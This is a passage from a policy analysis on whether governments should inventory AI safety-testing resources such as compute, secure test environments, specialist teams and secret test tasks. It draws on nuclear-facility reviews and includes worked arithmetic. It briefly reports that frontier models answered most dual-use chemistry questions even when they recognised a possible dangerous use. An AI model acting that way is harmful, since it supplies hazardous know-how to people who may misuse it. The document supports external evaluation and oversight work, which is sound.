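**(1 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 32 = 0.375, or more than one in three**

The same model could therefore look very capable or quite weak, depending on which tasks the testers chose. Running each task several times would remove some of the random variation in the results, but it would not make up for having so few tasks.

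Adding long tasks is slow because people have to do them first. If METR wanted 20 more tasks of 40 hours each and asked three people to attempt every one, it would need 2,400 hours of skilled work, or 60 working weeks for one person. Designing the tasks and checking the scoring would take more time. Governments and developers are probably trying to hire some of the same specialists who are qualified to do this work.

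Short questions take fewer resources to produce, but testers have to keep them secret. If a question appears in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly only because it has seen the question before. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US centre. Experts selected the questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers.

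The company tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%, so the test can still distinguish between models. The models also answered most questions even when they recognised a possible dangerous use. Scale and the US centre announced their partnership in February 2025, about 20 months before they published this first test. The questions may have taken less time to write, but a government that needs a new test should not expect one in a few weeks.

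NIST is also building up its own supply of exclusive test data, which its AI Technology Evaluation platform will use to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data make the results more trustworthy, but every outside tester who receives a copy adds to the risk of a leak, so secret tests are harder to share than software like Inspect.

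IFP expects that the US centre's tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". This is plausible for a test with a fixed threshold, such as whether a model will give useful instructions for making a particular weapon. It seems optimistic for measurements like METR's, because testers need longer tasks each time the models improve.

### Why demand is rising

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. If three developers each hosted ten evaluators, the cost at IFP's rate would be $10.5 million a year, slightly more than Congress allocates to the US centre. Finding 30 experienced people without taking them from existing testing teams would be harder than paying for them.

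Leading AI companies also signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump that month. It provides for external auditors, though AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Voluntary promises may produce less work than expected, because companies can withdraw from them or interpret them narrowly.

Legal duties are likely to create steadier demand. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to have independent external evaluators test the models that pose the greatest risks. Companies are exempt if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators could reduce the number of external tests without any company breaking the rules.

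Governments are also asking more of the testers they already have. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation of their models. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also calls for an international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The extra £120 million should help AISI expand, but until it has hired and trained more people, the new work will compete with its existing tests for staff.

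### What the existing lists record

Several public lists cover part of what a tester needs. The closest thing to a list of government testers is the membership of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026).

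The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met in San Diego that month to identify good practice and open questions in automated evaluations, as NIST (2026) reported. They met again in Seoul in July 2026.

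Agreed methods can save work, because one institute can use another's results with more confidence. But a country looking for help also needs to know which members have staff or secure facilities to spare, and the membership list doesn't include this. The British and American institutes, for example, are both members, though their budgets differ greatly.

*A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the OECD, the NEA's parent organisation, encourages governments to consider how much computing they have, how effectively people can use it, and how secure and sustainable it is. This helps a ministry plan for the whole economy. To plan for AI testing, the ministry would also have to find out how much of that computing evaluators can use, and how quickly they can get it when a developer offers them a model for a few weeks before release.

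The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are closer to the NEA's idea of a facility. They let companies test AI products, such as farm robots, under realistic conditions, and they cover manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities. They were not designed to test whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack, so counting them as dangerous-capability testing sites would overstate Europe's capacity for that work.

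California's auditor registry can help developers find an auditor and help the authorities see who is in the market. But being registered doesn't mean that a firm has free staff, people with security clearance or a safe place to run a cyber test. Two registered firms might also rely on the same contractor for the technical work.

AISI's overview describes a single institution more fully than any of these, because it gives staff, budget, computing and model access together. It omits how many tests AISI can run in a year and which of its resources would run out first. IFP's estimate covers the US centre in similar detail, but mainly describes what the centre would need rather than what it has.

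Public information about the US centre is also becoming harder to find. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November, according to AP, it had stopped publishing its research. Other countries can still ask the centre for results privately, but testers without that connection may spend scarce time repeating work it has already done.

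## Would an international inventory of AI testing resources help?

An international inventory would probably help most with secure test environments and specialist teams, because both are slow to replace. It would help less with computing power, which testers can get from many suppliers if they have the money. The similar plans described below, proposed by several organisations, mostly concern shared software, research funding or joint use of computers.

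### What governments and researchers have proposed

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed a declaration that mentions a "Trusted AI Commons". The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) describes this as a voluntary platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. It does not mention test sites or specialists. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* describes plans to discuss a similar repository, with a focus on the Global South. These resources are easy to copy, so one collection can serve many users, but it would not help a government find a chemist with security clearance.

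The Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments and other organisations together on global problems, has come closer to the NEA's approach. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on consultations that the Forum and a French AI safety centre held with researchers and funders in ten countries. The two organisations found no shared overview of which research had funding and where the most serious gaps were. They planned a joint research roadmap to guide donors and governments, with first results due in November 2026. Such a roadmap sets research priorities, whereas an inventory would record who can do the work and how long their funding will last.

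Other proposals concern shared equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that states working together on AI safety may need to build and maintain computers jointly, much as states share the costs of the CERN physics laboratory. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that pooling computing among AI companies would speed up safety testing and support smaller developers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took the smaller step of each running its own tests on the other's public models.

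Governments have also agreed to share staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 British announcement that the British and American institutes would explore staff exchanges. A later agreement between Britain and Australia provides for exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Such exchanges need at least an informal list of who has which skills.

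The NEA's reviews name the resources that might soon disappear and recommend a response to each. None of these plans, as described, would do that, though there may be other proposals.

### The case for an inventory

An inventory could reduce accidental duplication. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up AI institutes since the international network began. It warns that companies could face overlapping and confusing tests if every government develops its own standards. The institutes could also waste money if each built a cyber range, an isolated artificial network where testers can watch an AI agent attempt an attack. An institute that knew about its partners' ranges could ask to use one or build a different kind. Some duplication is still worth paying for because it provides an independent check.

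An inventory could also reveal gaps before a test begins. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the three joint tests that the international network published in 2024 and 2025. In the last one, a test of AI agents, the software that graded the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute could supply Kiswahili speakers, but the network had no Indian member to check Telugu and Hindi. With a list of the languages each team could check, the organisers might have looked for Indian help earlier.

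The third benefit is early warning that a team may break up. The Paris Peace Forum gives the example of a research fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support. If an inventory had recorded each team's main funder, other donors could have seen how many teams depended on the same one, although the inventory could not have predicted the collapse.

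Most losses should be easier to foresee. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions, and all of them ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a test of AI in African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of computing. The end date of a grant or computing credit is usually known from the start, so an inventory could show well in advance when several were due to expire.

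Finally, governments that want to share costs need to know what already exists. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* urges countries with similar interests to share procurement, standards and verification as far as they can. Ten such countries would find it hard to agree to pay for a test range if they did not know whether one of them already had a suitable one with time to spare.

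### How AI resources compare with nuclear rigs

The comparison in this table is analysis, and the replacement times are rough judgements that assume money is available.

| Resource | Most likely way to lose it | Time to replace it | Effect of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test rig | The owner stops paying | Many years | Data become more useful as more analysts check their codes against them |
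| Computing power | Another user pays more, or the provider withdraws it | Weeks to months | Each user leaves less for others |
| Access to a closed model | The developer or its government refuses | No substitute for that model | Little effect on other testers |
| Secure test environment | Funding ends or the operators leave | Months to years | Useful if outsiders can work there safely |
| Specialist team | Members leave for better-paid jobs | Years | Spreads skills, but takes staff time |
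| Secret test tasks | Someone leaks them | Months | The tasks lose value if they reach a developer |

**Computing power** is the AI testing resource least like a nuclear rig. PKL was useful for 47 years, but AI computers become outdated within a few years because newer chips do more work for the same money. One cluster can usually replace another, so a closure matters little if testers can rent time elsewhere. The greater danger is that testers cannot afford enough computing time.

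A shortage of computing can also distort the results. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the capability that evaluators measure keeps rising with the computing they can spend, so those with less will underestimate a model. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that testers see at least one success is:

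**with 10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%**

**with 100 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99%**

Testers who could run only ten attempts would more likely than not see the model fail every time. An inventory should therefore record how many computing hours an institute can count on, rather than how many chips its country owns.

Testers can lose **access to models** even if no facility closes. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted a US review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them. If the companies complied, AISI would have to wait, however good its staff and computers were, and a list of equipment would not show this weakness.

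**Secure test environments** are more like nuclear rigs when they depend on a guarded site, approved equipment and an experienced crew, but some consist mostly of software that engineers can copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic provided a model and AISI provided code for testing it on biology questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

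The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of questions as stand-ins. It showed that the two sides could agree on the procedure, but not that the procedure works on a large secret model. Anthropic could also see the testing code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets a stricter ideal of "double-blindness", in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot know exactly which tests are run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still found a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use.

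If enclaves become common, guarded sites for question-and-answer tests may become easier to find. Testers would still need a cyber range to see whether an agent can move through a network. An inventory should list environments that people have used successfully, since a published design is weak evidence that anyone can run a test next month.

**Specialist teams**, like the crews of nuclear rigs, have members who know things they have never written down. Nuclear experimenters often retired, but the Paris Peace Forum found that people who combine machine learning with practical security skills tend to move to laboratories with higher pay and better computing. They stay in the field, but may be unable to test their new employer's models independently.

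Testing AI takes a skilled team as well as equipment. In one project that Adan and colleagues studied, researchers in Barcelona designed and ran an evaluation of AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The evaluation needed only one consumer graphics card, so hardware costs did not keep the African institutions from running it themselves. Adan and colleagues attribute the difference between the institutions to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

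AI teams are easier to connect than nuclear crews because they can often work remotely. In 2001 the NEA experts allowed for "virtual" centres of excellence, whose members would work together from different places by telecommunications. This arrangement suits AI testing better than work on a cooling circuit, except where the material is too sensitive to leave a building.

**Secret test tasks** are the clearest exception to the nuclear model. PKL's measurements stay correct however many people read them, but an AI model may train on leaked questions. Suppose a model can properly answer half the questions in a test. If a fifth of them leak and it answers all of those correctly, its score will be:

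**0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%**

The testers would see a ten-percentage-point improvement unrelated to the model's ability. An inventory should therefore list each test, what it covers and whom to contact, but not the questions.

### Objections and replies

**A list of sensitive sites would help attackers.** *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that building shared infrastructure on top of national systems may expose sensitive details of those systems to adversaries. An inventory could create the same risk, especially if it named the staff who can assess weapons tests.

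Limiting what each reader can see would reduce the danger. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. A public entry could give only an institute's name and subjects, with no address or network diagram. But a public list showing that a country had nobody qualified to test models for biological weapons risks would help potential attackers as well as donors, so information about such gaps probably has to stay private.

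**Companies and governments will not disclose enough.** Commercial secrecy hindered the nuclear reviews too, and AI developers and security agencies have more to keep secret. The Paris Peace Forum notes that the US National Security Agency is to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and share the findings only "as appropriate".

Developers disclose a good deal under confidential agreements. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards. An inventory would need much less information from them, mainly whether outside testers could get access, on what terms and for how long.

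Governments could also require institutes to list their testing resources in the inventory before receiving shared funding. This would bring in institutes that need the money but not those that can manage without it, so the inventory would still underestimate what exists. Users should therefore not take a blank as evidence that a resource doesn't exist, and should treat it as unknown.

**Entries would soon be out of date.** The nuclear experts warned about "snapshots" in 2001, and lost FARO while they were still writing. AI changes faster. According to the Paris Peace Forum, national institutes found in early 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued for a year, the tasks would become longer by a factor of:

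**2^(12 ÷ 4.7) = 5.9**

A cyber range that was hard enough in January could be too easy by December, so a report printed every few years would be useless, and even an annual list would contain errors. The inventory should therefore be small, and its entries should expire. A short list that somebody checks is more useful than a catalogue of 500 entries whose owners no longer respond.

The nuclear record largely supports the objection that a list without money changes little. Facilities benefited from the 2001 review through the joint projects that followed it (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2007).

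An unfunded AI inventory could still help a tester find a partner with spare capacity. The Paris Peace Forum also thinks its field is constrained more by how funders allocate money than by the total amount. If so, better information could improve results without a larger budget. But an inventory would do little for a team whose funding for salaries runs out in six months.

**The strongest institutes might gain most from an inventory.** Findings by Adan and colleagues suggest this problem, although they do not discuss an inventory. They found that the institutes leading each joint test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the 2025 test of agents, but the published record does not show that it ran any models. Canada, a much richer country, had no documented role in running models either. Adan and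 colleagues caution that both countries may have chosen their roles.

If an inventory listed Kenya only as a source of Kiswahili speakers, other institutes might keep asking it for translations. If the entry also listed Kenya as having staff but no computing of its own, those institutes could see that they might help by providing computing. Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

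### A worked example

The 2001 nuclear criteria can be applied to three hypothetical resources: a cyber range that costs $3 million a year, a general-purpose computing cluster that cost $40 million, and a team of eight biosecurity specialists with security clearance. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per specialist, the team costs $2.8 million a year.

| Question from 2001 | Cyber range | Computing cluster | Biosecurity team |
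|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an open safety issue? | Yes: can AI agents break into the controls of a power grid? | Not one of its own, though many tests use it | Yes: can models help someone make a biological weapon? |
| Is the resource under threat? | Yes: funding ends in nine months | No: funding is secure for three years | Yes: three members have offers from companies |
| Is it unique to the field? | Partly: armed forces also use cyber ranges | No | Partly: biodefence agencies employ similar people |
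| Is it flexible? | Yes: engineers can rebuild the network for each test | Yes | Yes, within biology |
| Does it have a committed owner? | Yes: the owner will pay half | Yes | Partly: the employer cannot match the offers |
| Does it cost at least $1 million? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cyber range is the best candidate for a joint project. If its owner paid half and six other countries split the rest equally, each of the six would pay $250,000 a year. But joint projects are slow to arrange, and the range has only nine months of funding left. The owner would need temporary funding while the countries negotiated.

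The cluster is the most expensive of the three and the weakest candidate. It is not under threat, and testers could use a different one. They might still be unable to get time on it when a developer offers them a model at short notice, but an agreement to reserve some hours for urgent tests would solve this more cheaply than a joint project. The cluster would be a stronger candidate if it were the only one developers trusted to hold their unreleased models, because it would then be a secure test environment and hard to replace.

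The uniqueness question in the nuclear criteria fits the biosecurity team badly. It is based on the assumption that other industries will replace a lost resource, but biodefence agencies may not lend their specialists to AI testers. For AI, it would be better to ask whether anyone else would keep the resource available for testing models.

The cost threshold is also misleading for teams. If the three members with job offers left, the loss in salaries and overheads would be about $1.05 million, barely above the 2001 cut-off. If only two left, it would be $700,000 and fall below the cut-off, even if no one else on the team could judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. An AI inventory should therefore record how many departures would stop a team from working.

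A joint project might not keep the team together either, since its members could leave halfway through. More useful responses might include longer contracts, a second team in another country, or exchanges that let younger specialists learn from the eight before any of them leave. The team also has to teach without revealing secrets, which limits who can take part.

These results depend on the invented details. If the range had three more years of funding, for example, it would not count as under threat and would belong on a monitoring list. The example also assumes that the owners describe the threat honestly.

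### What a useful inventory would need

A useful inventory entry would list what the resource can test, in which languages, how soon an outside team could use it, its main funder, and the date when funding ends. For computers and models, it should also list who can withdraw access and how much notice they must give. For a secure test environment, it should include the date of the last successful test, so readers can tell a working system from an old description.

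The work of Adan and colleagues suggests two more entries. One is whether visiting testers can run models themselves or only send in tasks for the host to run. The other is whether they may publish their findings separately and keep using the tools they helped build. Two institutes that both offer "access" might differ on these points.

**Who should see it.** IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests three levels of membership for the network. Core members would be countries with an established institute, associate members would have access to selected shared resources, and observers could include companies and universities. An inventory could follow a similar pattern:

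- The public would see each institute's name, subjects and contact address.
- Network members would also see capacity, waiting times and funding dates.
- A small group of officials would see the locations of sensitive sites and which specialist skills were about to be lost.

Companies should not see enough detail about secret tests to prepare for them. Deciding what associate members should see is harder, because a country with a new institute needs information about spare capacity more than a country with an established one does. Giving it only the public list would defeat much of the inventory's purpose.

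Owners could confirm their resources' availability and funding dates every three months, which should take minutes if the form is short. They should report a closure, a lost permission or the departure of a key specialist as soon as they know. An entry that nobody has confirmed for six months would carry a warning, and after a year it would be removed. Once a year, experts could review which losses would matter most. In 2001, the NEA experts similarly asked the CSNI's working groups to keep technical information readily available and not tie it only to annual meetings.

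The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most natural host for the inventory. Its members already run tests together, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes shared guidance from their meeting in Seoul. But Britain coordinates the network and would be judging entries from its own institute. A small secretariat could collect the facts, and experts from elsewhere could assess each resource.

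The OECD has more experience with this kind of work through the NEA, which has rules for joint projects and for sharing their results, but neither Kenya nor Singapore is an OECD member, so both would need a special arrangement. India has also shown interest in hosting shared resources. According to Tech Policy Press, during its G20 presidency and before it promoted the AI commons, India offered to host a global repository of digital public infrastructure. A platform open to all 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration could hold the public part of an inventory, but would be a poor place for the rest because those countries include the United States, China and Russia.

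The network's founding documents do not settle who could pay for a response. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the Seoul Statement, which set out the plan for the network, says only that cooperation "may include" sharing resources and defines no specific mechanism. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the American government's evaluation programme does not fund outside research.

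Pooled funding has precedents. The Paris Peace Forum describes the Common Good Cyber Fund, through which five foreign ministries and an American foundation support non-profit cybersecurity groups. The fund expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. Britain's Alignment Project, a research fund open to international applicants, also combines money from several sources. AI companies contribute to another fund, though relying on it would make testers less independent of those companies.

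An emergency fund need not be large. Keeping both the invented cyber range and the biosecurity team going for six months would cost:

**($3.0 million + $2.8 million) ÷ 2 = $2.9 million**

That would give their owners time to seek longer commitments, though the specialists could still leave for better-paid jobs. The countries in the network could share the cost, and each could decide separately whether to join a longer project. They would also need to agree in advance on who can release the money, because getting ten ministries to approve every grant could easily take longer than six months.
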